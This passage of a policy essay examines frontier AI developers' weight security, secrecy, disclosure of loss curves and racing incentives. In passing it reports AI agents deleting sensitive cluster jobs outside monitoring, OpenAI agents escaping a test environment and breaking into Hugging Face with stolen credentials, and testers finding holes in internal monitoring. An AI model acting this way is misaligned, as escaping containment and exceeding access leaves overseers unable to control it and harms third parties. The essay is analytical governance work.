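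Developers can also drop their security commitments. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with a list of things it plans to do whatever its competitors do and a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends security at roughly SL4 for models that could replace scarce weapons specialists or automate AI research, but says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It does plan to fund "moonshot" research into unusually strong security, and two such projects had begun by April, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026).

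In its commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI prefers honesty about such limits to commitments that a company won't keep. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for "High" security controls once a model could, for example, help a novice make a known biological weapon. It lists types of control, such as access management and audits, without saying which attackers they should stop. For "Critical" models, the most dangerous grade, OpenAI had not yet written a security standard and promised to halt development until it had one. The missing standard became a practical problem in August 2026, when OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking ability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no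 plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training runs no longer have live internet access, and that a model must now pass a review before staff can use it. OpenAI made these changes after a research model gained limited internet access, so they are mainly meant to contain the model. A training run with fewer outside connections should also be harder to steal from.

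Google DeepMind specifies security levels most clearly. It recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate that research. For a model that could help make a biological weapon, its recommended minimum is lower than Anthropic's, because SL2 isn't designed to stop organised gangs. Google may well exceed this minimum, but its framework doesn't show whether it does.

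### Anthropic's assessment of itself

Anthropic published its latest risk report on 14 August 2026. A review on the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), confirms that the report's appendix on weight security excludes sophisticated insiders and states with chains of new exploits. Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers.

Anthropic's claim about its own weakness is strong evidence, because the company sells its models to businesses that care about security and has no obvious commercial reason to invent one. Its claim about other developers is weaker evidence, because Anthropic can't inspect their systems and benefits from the comparison.

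The appendix lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, lists of permitted programs, and hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts. Several resemble RAND's measures for SL3. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten, which is reasonable because the caveats could help an attacker. But readers can't tell which six, so two-person approval, for example, might apply everywhere or have large exceptions.

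Anthropic expects weight theft to become harder to prevent because it is adding computing capacity from several providers, some with less mature security than others, and because AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences mature. It also notes that as its work against distillation makes Claude harder to misuse through ordinary accounts, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

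One likely target is Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Staff use it heavily for coding and generating data, Axios reported, and the company has no plans to release it. Outsiders can't distill an unreleased model, so anyone who wants Model 2 would have to steal it.

A self-assessment can only include the failures that a company has noticed, and two incidents in the same report show how Anthropic missed some. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) recounts that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback contractors. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. In the other incident, AI agents working outside the company's monitoring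 deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. Neither incident exposed weights, but the theft of weights could go unnoticed because copying a file leaves the original in place.

Outsiders have checked little of this. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a report only when the report is heavily redacted and covers models that can automate AI research. The trust that helps govern the company can request a review at other times, but had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

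Outside reviews can reveal weaknesses in a developer's claims and safeguards. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, drew on private material from Anthropic about a different part of the company's February report. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding that the risk was very low. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. No comparable review of the security of Anthropic's model weights is public.

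### The reviews reported in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the newspaper's report to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. The newspaper also quoted Brianna Rosen, who once worked at the White House's National Security Council and has researched how both companies protect their systems. She said they were "not even fully" at SL3.

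Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its questions. Other reports, including *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) from the Israeli outlet ynet, took the same rating from the Financial Times, so they add no independent support.

Anthropic's objection is serious because many of the differences between SL2 and SL3 are invisible from outside, such as how many people can copy the weights and whether the machines that store them do anything else. A reviewer without access has to rely on documents and on what people say, and could miss a weak control as easily as a strong one. The objection therefore makes the rating less certain but doesn't show that it is too low.

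The rating also fits what Anthropic has published. RAND designed SL3 to stop insiders as well as crime syndicates, but Anthropic says sophisticated insiders are out of scope. A reader could therefore conclude from the August report and RAND's definitions alone that Anthropic probably falls a little short of full SL3.

OpenAI has not published a similar list of attackers it can't stop, so the report adds more to what outsiders know about OpenAI. Its claims about OpenAI are also less certain, because they rest on the two anonymous sources and Rosen. The accounts of the story give no rating for Google.

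SL3 is not meant to stop a state. A developer "at or just below SL3" that fully reached that level would be safer from gangs and disgruntled employees, but it would still need SL4 to be likely to stop a foreign intelligence agency's standard operations.

### What intruders have reached

In October 2026, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said their AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. They said the agents had reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026).

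Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion. It said the agents had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards of security research.

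Both sides agree that outsiders got in, and neither says they reached the weights. This fits one of Anthropic's ten controls, which divides its network so that an intruder in one part can't move freely to another. But it is weak evidence that the division would stop a state. Cathedral found a way into the business systems, which is much easier than getting from there to the weights, and a state could spend months on the second step.

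The intrusion is more worrying for the attacks that Anthropic excludes. Knowing who works on what and how much they earn would help someone trying to recruit an employee. Internal messages can also contain research ideas, as OpenAI found in 2023 when a hacker read its staff forum. How the intruder got in also matters, because Anthropic's own recommendations for preventing opportunistic weight theft include central control of third-party applications.

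In another breach, in April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key. The key worked on several models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic says it shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and that nobody reached the weights. This may be the same incident as the unauthorised use of Mythos that Bloomberg reported that month, since the dates fit and both involve contractors. The quick response is reassuring, but it came after about two weeks of access, which would be long enough to move about 1.2 terabytes at 1 megabyte a second.

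Anthropic has more publicly known incidents than Google, but this is poor evidence that its security is worse, because Anthropic publishes more about its own failures and outside researchers chose it as a target.

### What the rules require

No law in the United States sets a minimum level of security for model weights. California comes closest with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Most of its requirements apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework that explains how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. The state can fine developers up to $1 million per violation, including when they don't follow their own frameworks.

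SB 53 lets the state enforce a developer's promises but leaves the developer to decide what to promise, so a cautious lawyer would advise promising less. The maximum fine is small for a company like Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter.

The law's definitions leave two other gaps. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models used fewer. Those models may fall outside the duty, though Anthropic's voluntary policy still covers them. Developers must also report stolen weights as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence agency copied a model and quietly used it for research, the developer could know about the theft and still have no duty under that definition to tell California.

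The European Union's AI Act requires more, including "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the buildings and machines that hold them. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply.

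Signatories have to name the attackers their security should stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any others the company expects. The first two are roughly the attackers SL3 is meant to stop, although the code doesn't use RAND's levels. Anthropic could argue that its protection against basic insider risk is enough, and regulators would have to decide whether it is. Signatories must also tell the EU's AI Office about stolen weights within five days of finding out, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

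| Rule | Binding? | Minimum level of weight security | Duty to report a theft that hurts nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | None; the developer describes its own | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Act is; the code is voluntary | "Adequate"; the company names the attackers | Yes, within five days |
| White House accord | No | Standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 | None announced |

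The White House accord is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

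An auditor with access to a company's systems could address Anthropic's complaint about the RAND reviews, but that depends on what the standards require. If they cover weight security and use a scale like RAND's, the public might get the first comparable ratings of six companies. If they require only a written security policy, an auditor could approve a company whose weights a state could easily steal. The companies are due to hire their auditors before anyone has set the standards.

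### Is competition the reason for weak security?

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies' spending on cybersecurity doesn't match their statements about the risks. A common explanation is that a developer that slowed down would fall behind rivals that didn't. Anthropic makes a similar argument about safety measures in general, saying that if responsible developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

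Fear of losing ground explains some missing security measures better than others. Guards, security engineers and outside testers cost money but needn't delay a model. The measures Rosen thinks are necessary include isolating systems from outside networks and restricting what employees can see, and she accepts that they could slow development, according to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Fear of losing ground could explain why a company avoids those measures, but it does little to excuse a forgotten filter setting or a flaw in a contractor's platform.

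A developer might also underinvest in security even if it had no rivals. Suppose better security costs $300 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 20% to 5%. If a theft would cost the developer $1 billion, better security saves it an average of $150 million a year, which is less than the developer would spend. If the same theft would cost everyone else another $5 billion, through cyberattacks for example, the average saving to society as a whole is $900 million a year, well above the price. The figures are illustrative, but the problem arises whenever other people bear most of the harm.

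Competition can give a leading developer a reason to spend more on security. If a competitor gets its model weights, the developer loses some of its lead, and the loss is greater when the lead is larger.

Anthropic has made a promise that could eventually test whether competition is the real obstacle to stronger security. If it develops a model that can automate its research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It thinks this would probably require security close to SL4 for such a model. If Anthropic then refused to delay, that would show that competition was not the real obstacle. But the condition is hard to meet because competitors keep their best models private, so Anthropic may never have clear evidence of how far behind they are.

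Competition is probably a large part of why developers haven't isolated their research, but only a small part of why they have neglected less disruptive security measures. A rule that slows research has to bind all the main competitors at once, or the company that follows it loses ground. A single company could adopt the less disruptive measures immediately, and liability for the harm from stolen weights would give it a reason to.

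### Can only the government close the gap?

When it introduced the new version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) argued that a company might not be able to reach the highest security levels alone. It cited RAND's 2024 view that defending weights against the most capable states was not yet possible and would require help from the national security community. Rosen also wants the government to give developers classified threat assessments and specialist advice. Meserole, speaking for the industry, asked Congress to strengthen existing partnerships and information-sharing.

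The argument is convincing for SL5, because vetting staff and suppliers against a state depends partly on what only intelligence agencies know.

That argument is much less convincing for the current gap. If Anthropic and OpenAI are at or just below SL3, their next steps are to finish SL3 and start on SL4. A rich company can do most of that work itself and hire some of the expertise. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

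Government advice also wouldn't change a developer's incentives. A company that knows how to isolate its research, but fears losing the lead if it does, will still have that fear after a classified briefing. Neuberger argues that the laboratories should "be required to do a lot more". Anthropic (2026) has proposed that developers publish a risk report at least every six months, which would make weak security easier to see but would not require anyone to fix it.

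A security requirement for every American developer would remove the disadvantage of adopting the measures before domestic competitors do. Chinese developers would not have to follow it, so American companies could still lose time to them. The American companies would lose less than the delay alone suggests if the requirement also stopped Chinese developers, or their government, from stealing their results.

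## How fear of copying changes what developers publish

A developer that can't be sure of keeping intruders out can still limit what it publishes. Leading developers now publish much less about how they train their models than they did before 2023, although OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released figures they used to withhold.

### Security and secrecy

Security means keeping people from seeing or taking something without permission, while secrecy means choosing not to tell people about it. Developers usually combine them, but either can exist without the other.

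OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 is an example of security with little secrecy. It gave the model's size, architecture and mix of training text, while the weights stayed on servers OpenAI controlled. Other groups could try to build something similar, and several did, but they couldn't take GPT-3 itself.

By early 2023, OpenAI had decided not to publish technical details about its next model, but its security was too weak to stop a hacker from finding technical information on its staff forum. OpenAI also kept the break-in secret, so other developers got no warning.

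A developer worried about copying may keep more secret than is good for everyone else, because secrecy mostly harms outsiders who wanted the information. Security, by contrast, mostly burdens the developer itself, which has to pay for guards and accept slower research.

### How developers came to publish less

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave test results but not the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, but that he expected safety to matter more as models improved.

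Google DeepMind had a strong tradition of publishing, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that the company had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. One employee said it had also blocked a paper that compared Google's Gemini unfavorably with GPT-4. The delay can protect a technique from copying until a product uses it, while blocking an unflattering comparison protects only the company's reputation.

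The best data on how much developers publish come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academics score companies on 100 questions about their models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The companies were most secretive about their training data, their training compute and how people used their models after release.

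The fall in the average score probably exaggerates the change in what developers publish. Stanford HAI, the university institute behind the project, points out that the researchers revised their questions in 2025 for the first time. They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI that year, which changed the group being averaged. But adding companies can't explain why Meta's own score fell from 60 to 31.

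*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) found that companies' combined score on questions about compute rose from 17% to 51% in about seven months. Much of the improvement came from companies giving the researchers information they had never published. They evidently could have shared it earlier, so fear of copying can't have been the only reason they hadn't. Some may never have had a reason to publish it.

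Even a company that releases a model's weights for anyone to run may withhold details of how it trained the model. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it described their architecture down to the number of attention heads in each layer. But it described the training data only in general terms, as text amounting to trillions of tokens, which is too little for anyone outside OpenAI to repeat the training.

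Anthropic's agreement with METR in autumn 2026 was more open in that it let METR's staff see confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and publish their main conclusions. However, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could accelerate other developers.

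### Commercial reasons and safety reasons

It is hard to tell why a developer is withholding something when it has both commercial and safety reasons to do so. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is an example.

Anthropic said it wanted companies to fix their software before attackers could use Mythos. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) tests this reasoning with a game-theoretic model of an attacker and a defender. If both get a new AI model at once, neither gains an advantage. If the defender gets it first, the attacker has only the previous generation while the defender fixes flaws. Under the paper's assumptions, early access for the defender cut the frequency of attacks by about a quarter, from 0.34 to 0.26.

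This benefit disappears if attackers get the new model too, so the reported unauthorised use of Mythos weakens the case for the restricted release as Anthropic carried it out. Still, unauthorised use by a handful of people is much better than letting any criminal buy access.

The restriction also helped Anthropic commercially, because it kept Mythos from distillers and gave Anthropic's staff a better model than any the company sold to the public.

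Anthropic's next steps suggest that safety was a real reason. It publicly described what Mythos could do, which alerted rivals that such a model was possible. About two months later it released Fable 5 to the public. The two models have the same pretraining loss, 0.250, according to 机器之心, so they may share the same pretrained base. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to stop rivals learning from the model, it would have had good reason to wait longer. But announcing that a model is too powerful to sell is effective advertising, so the evidence doesn't rule out a commercial motive.

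A decision reveals more when the two motives conflict. If the Financial Times' source was right about the Gemini paper, Google DeepMind put its commercial interests ahead of informing people about its model's weaknesses. OpenAI did the opposite in November 2026, when it published figures it expected to help its competitors.

### The wait between finishing and releasing a model

The longer a developer waits to release a model, the more out of date outsiders' knowledge becomes.

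There is little data on how long developers wait to release a model after training it. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work and improvements before it released GPT-4. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months earlier. The wait was about two to five months if he meant the original version, released in June 2024, or six to nine months if he meant the October update. Models that Anthropic had internally by August and September 2026 were still private in early December. These examples are too few to show whether the wait is getting longer.

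A developer can gain a lot during this period. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes a post in which Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, called Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while it wasn't generally available. Sottiaux said productivity had risen so much that the team brought some plans forward by six months. This is one employee's impression of the company's own product, but it shows why a developer might not hurry to release its best model.

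*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question thought companies would keep models capable of AI research to themselves, while a fifth expected a public release. One predicted that companies would train a large model, keep it private to prevent distillation, and distil it themselves into cheaper models for sale. Others thought that leaks, the need for revenue and the industry's habit of boasting would work against this secrecy.

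Safety concerns could also keep models private for longer. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Parekh's summary in *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (2026), many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable models.

### What the loss curves reveal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, including one it had not released. Anthropic published its own figures on 4 December, going back to the first Claude model in 2023.

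The calculation is simple, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains. Give a model the words "I really like" and look up the probability it assigns to the word that actually comes next, such as "chocolate". Do this for every token in a test text, take the natural logarithm of each probability, average the results and remove the minus sign:

*loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n*

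OpenAI's loss figures are easier to interpret as probabilities. GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 means it typically gave the correct token a probability of 37% (e^−0.99). GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 corresponds to 47%, and the unreleased model's 0.732 to 48%. Even a slightly better guess at every token can reflect a much better understanding of the text.

The curve is most useful to a rival as a record of how fast OpenAI's models improve. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's released models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A six-month wait before release would therefore hide an improvement of about 0.078 at the new pace, compared with about 0.011 at the old one. OpenAI measured the loss on a fairly small sample of its own code, so some of the apparent acceleration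 might come from the way it measured.

Competitors can also use the curve to make forecasts. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If OpenAI's loss kept falling at 0.156 a year from the unreleased model's 0.732, it would reach that range in about February or March 2027. The trend is based on only a few months of data, so the forecast could easily be wrong, but a rival couldn't have made it before November.

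The curve doesn't show how OpenAI achieved the improvement. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs. Even then, a competitor would learn only that better methods existed.

### Why the two companies' figures can't be compared

Anthropic's latest internal model has a loss of 0.225 and OpenAI's has 0.732. Only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves can be compared, not these values, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Both curves became steeper in 2026.

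The table shows the problem by listing each model's loss beside its score on Anthropic's index of general capability, using figures reported by 机器之心. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their publicly available form, so the scores may slightly favour Claude.

| Model | Loss, on its developer's own test | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
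| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have similar scores, but GPT-4o's loss is more than three times as high. Some texts are easier to predict than others. Models can also divide the same text into different tokens. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another splits it into 200 with an average loss of 1.0. The total loss is 200 in both cases, so the models predict the passage equally well, even though the second has a higher loss per token.

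Measuring loss per byte of text, rather than per token, makes it possible to compare models that use different tokenizers. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* uses this measure to compare models from several developers on the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic would also need a shared test text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think an outside body could easily provide one (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). That body would have to keep the text private, or a developer could train on it and get an artificially low loss.

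Even a comparable loss figure would miss much of what makes a model useful. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o because loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, capability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If closed models are similar, someone who saw only the loss curve would miss about half of the progress.

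### Why both companies published

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Such an agreement requires a shared measure, so somebody had to publish one first. Pachocki thought the need was urgent enough to outweigh the help that publishing gave competitors.

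Kaplan welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's curve in response, but argued against relying on loss as a limit. Developers could turn to more reinforcement learning, which the limit wouldn't cover. They could also make their loss look worse with almost no harm to their business, because customers don't pay for a low loss. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a developer could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give Z a probability of zero, so its measured loss would be infinite on any text that contained one.

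Rivalry may have encouraged openness here. Some people who praised OpenAI's disclosure pointed out that Anthropic had shared less, and Mowshowitz publicly called on Anthropic to do the same, which it did four days later. Good loss figures also show investors and potential recruits that a company's unreleased models are strong. Neither company gave this as a reason, but it made the decision easier. A developer whose progress had stalled would find it much harder to follow their example.

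### Other measures of progress

Anthropic wants companies to report AI's share of their research, their oversight of AI agents and their use of computing capacity, and it has published its own current figures for all three. It also plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations check such figures, with about as much access as its internal risk teams have.

OpenAI has released some similar data. By mid-August 2026, its research staff used 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day to run models, according to company figures quoted by Liberty. Both figures measure activity rather than results, so a researcher who asks ten agents to repeat a failed experiment raises both without learning anything.

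Figures like these show roughly how fast a company is moving but not its methods, so they help a rival much less than a training recipe would. How a company divides its computing power is more sensitive. A sudden shift towards reinforcement learning, for example, could reveal where it expects its next gains. A company could reduce this problem by giving evaluators the details immediately and publishing only broad categories several months later.

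But an evaluator's word can only partly replace published evidence. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to combine it. Other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently, but the redactions kept them from seeing it.

### Does the argument for secrecy work?

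A developer that defends secrecy on safety grounds needs four claims to hold:

1. Publishing the information would help others build equally capable models.
2. They couldn't soon get the same knowledge another way.
3. The developer will use its lead more safely than they would.
4. The benefit is greater than the harm to everyone who needs the information.

Publishing helps competitors when it reveals a technique they can use, as the spread of the transformer showed. Test results, safety incidents and loss figures are far less helpful, because a competitor can't train a model with them. The risk of copying therefore justifies withholding a training recipe, but not refusing to discuss a model's failures.

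Rivals seem to catch up fairly quickly despite the secrecy. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026. A more recent comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Both analyses use released models, so they leave out any lead that developers keep in-house. They also can't show how much shorter the delay would be if developers published their methods. Still, they suggest that secrecy protects most advances for months rather than years.

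The weakest argument for secrecy is that a developer will use its lead safely. Every developer can believe it is more responsible than its rivals, but they can't all be right. Outsiders could check the claim by looking at how a company tests and controls its best models, but companies often keep that information secret. The case for withholding knowledge that would be dangerous in anyone's hands, such as how to make a model help with biological weapons, is stronger because it doesn't require trust in the company.

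Whether secrecy does more good than harm depends mainly on what outsiders would have done with the information. Independent researchers can find failures that a company's own staff missed, but only if they can test the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that outsiders who can't measure what an unreleased model can do also can't judge how much damage a thief could cause with it. This makes it harder to decide how much security the public should demand. Hiding reasoning traces similarly hinders outside safety research.

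Public oversight also suffers. When a released product goes wrong, customers complain and the company often fixes it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that this pressure disappears when a company uses a model only in-house, even though the model may help design the company's future products. Rules meant for deployed models may not cover this use, because a company can describe it as research.

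Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that developers should have to offer a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a more capable one. This would give outsiders a chance to find the model's faults first, but it would also give distillers time to collect its answers and criminals time to misuse it. The proposal is attractive for a model that is reasonably safe to release, but not for one like Mythos, where giving independent evaluators access would provide some of the same scrutiny with less risk.

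### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outsiders often depend on employees to tell them when something is wrong. Strict secrecy makes that harder, because a company may treat a warning as a leak. Compartmentalisation also makes it harder, because each employee sees less of the evidence.

OpenAI's dismissal of three members of its safety team shows how hard it can be to tell a leak from a warning. The dispute followed the escape of OpenAI's AI agents from a test environment in July 2026. The agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on OpenAI's investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third person dismissed, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

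The dismissals became public on 1 October. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It described a pattern of misconduct but published no specific allegations and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

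The three gave a different account in a joint letter and separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

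The letter also denies that they were the source of a September article about whether OpenAI could still monitor its Astra model. It warns that the dismissals have made other employees afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. Both could be partly true, since someone can raise a genuine safety concern and also break a confidentiality rule. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to discuss former employees in detail. But its silence leaves current staff unsure what they are allowed to tell an auditor, and cautious people will tell the auditor less. Some staff still spoke anonymously to a journalist for Axios's November report on the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic.

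OpenAI could show the evidence to an independent investigator without publishing research secrets. It could also give employees written rules about what they may share with auditors, and let the auditors report any attempt to restrict them. METR's agreement with Anthropic already includes a limited protection of this kind, allowing METR to tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something important.

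## How theft and observation affect the race between developers

A developer that is well ahead of its rivals can pause to make its model safer, while one that is barely ahead may lose its lead by pausing. Theft can suddenly close the gap between developers, which is the main reason to think that poor security makes the race more dangerous. Observation has a less predictable effect, because a developer may hurry if it learns that a rival is close behind, but relax if it learns that the rival is far behind or has slowed down.

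### How theft can use up a lead

Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, illustrates why a lead matters with a hypothetical developer that needs six months to build and test controls for an advanced AI after the AI works. With a year's lead, the developer can do this and still be first, but with a month's lead it has to choose between the controls and staying ahead. The same problem arises if the controls make the AI much slower, because a rival without them could overtake the developer.

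Bostrom was writing about developers who publish their research. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. Theft has a similar effect, except that only the thief benefits and the victim may not know about it.

A developer that steals the leader's model catches up on the day of the theft, but then has to make its own progress. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at 74% and China's at 14%. A developer with about a fifth of the leader's chips can run fewer experiments and fewer copies of the stolen model to help with those experiments.

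The table shows what this could mean for a follower that starts seven months behind, the average Chinese lag since 2023 according to Just Security. It assumes the follower progresses at half the leader's speed and measures the gap in months of the leader's progress.

| | No theft | Follower steals the leader's weights |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Leader 7 months ahead | Level |
| After the leader pauses for 6 months | Leader 4 months ahead | Follower 3 months ahead |
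| After 6 more months, with both working | Leader 7 months ahead | Level |

If the leader never paused, it would rebuild its seven-month lead in 14 months. A single theft of weights therefore doesn't let a follower with fewer chips catch up permanently, but the leader could then lose its position by pausing for safety. The follower could stay level by stealing every new model, and it could speed up permanently if it stole training techniques as well.

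Losing a lead harms safety only if the leader would have used the lead for safety. Anthropic's promise to delay a model that can automate its research applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. If Anthropic discovered that a competitor had stolen the model, the promise would no longer apply, even though a delay might be most useful then.

The leading developer won't speed up in response to a theft it never notices. The danger then comes from the thief, who may run the model with fewer safeguards. If two developers each had an independent 20% chance of causing a disaster with the same model, the chance of at least one disaster would be 36%.

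Theft could also make racing less attractive, because a developer gains less from being first if others can copy the result. Goldstein and Salib argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that China's rapid progress makes collaboration the rational choice for the United States. A government that expects to be copied whatever it does should find this persuasive, but one that thinks a few months' lead could be decisive would be more likely to hurry and tighten its security.

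Theft could also lead a follower to use a risky technology that it would otherwise have left unused. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a model in which a follower that is only moderately hostile to the leader doesn't use such a technology unless it catches up, and theft is one way to catch up.

### A simple model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of teams that trade safety for speed. It makes these assumptions:

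- Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and *µ*.
- It chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
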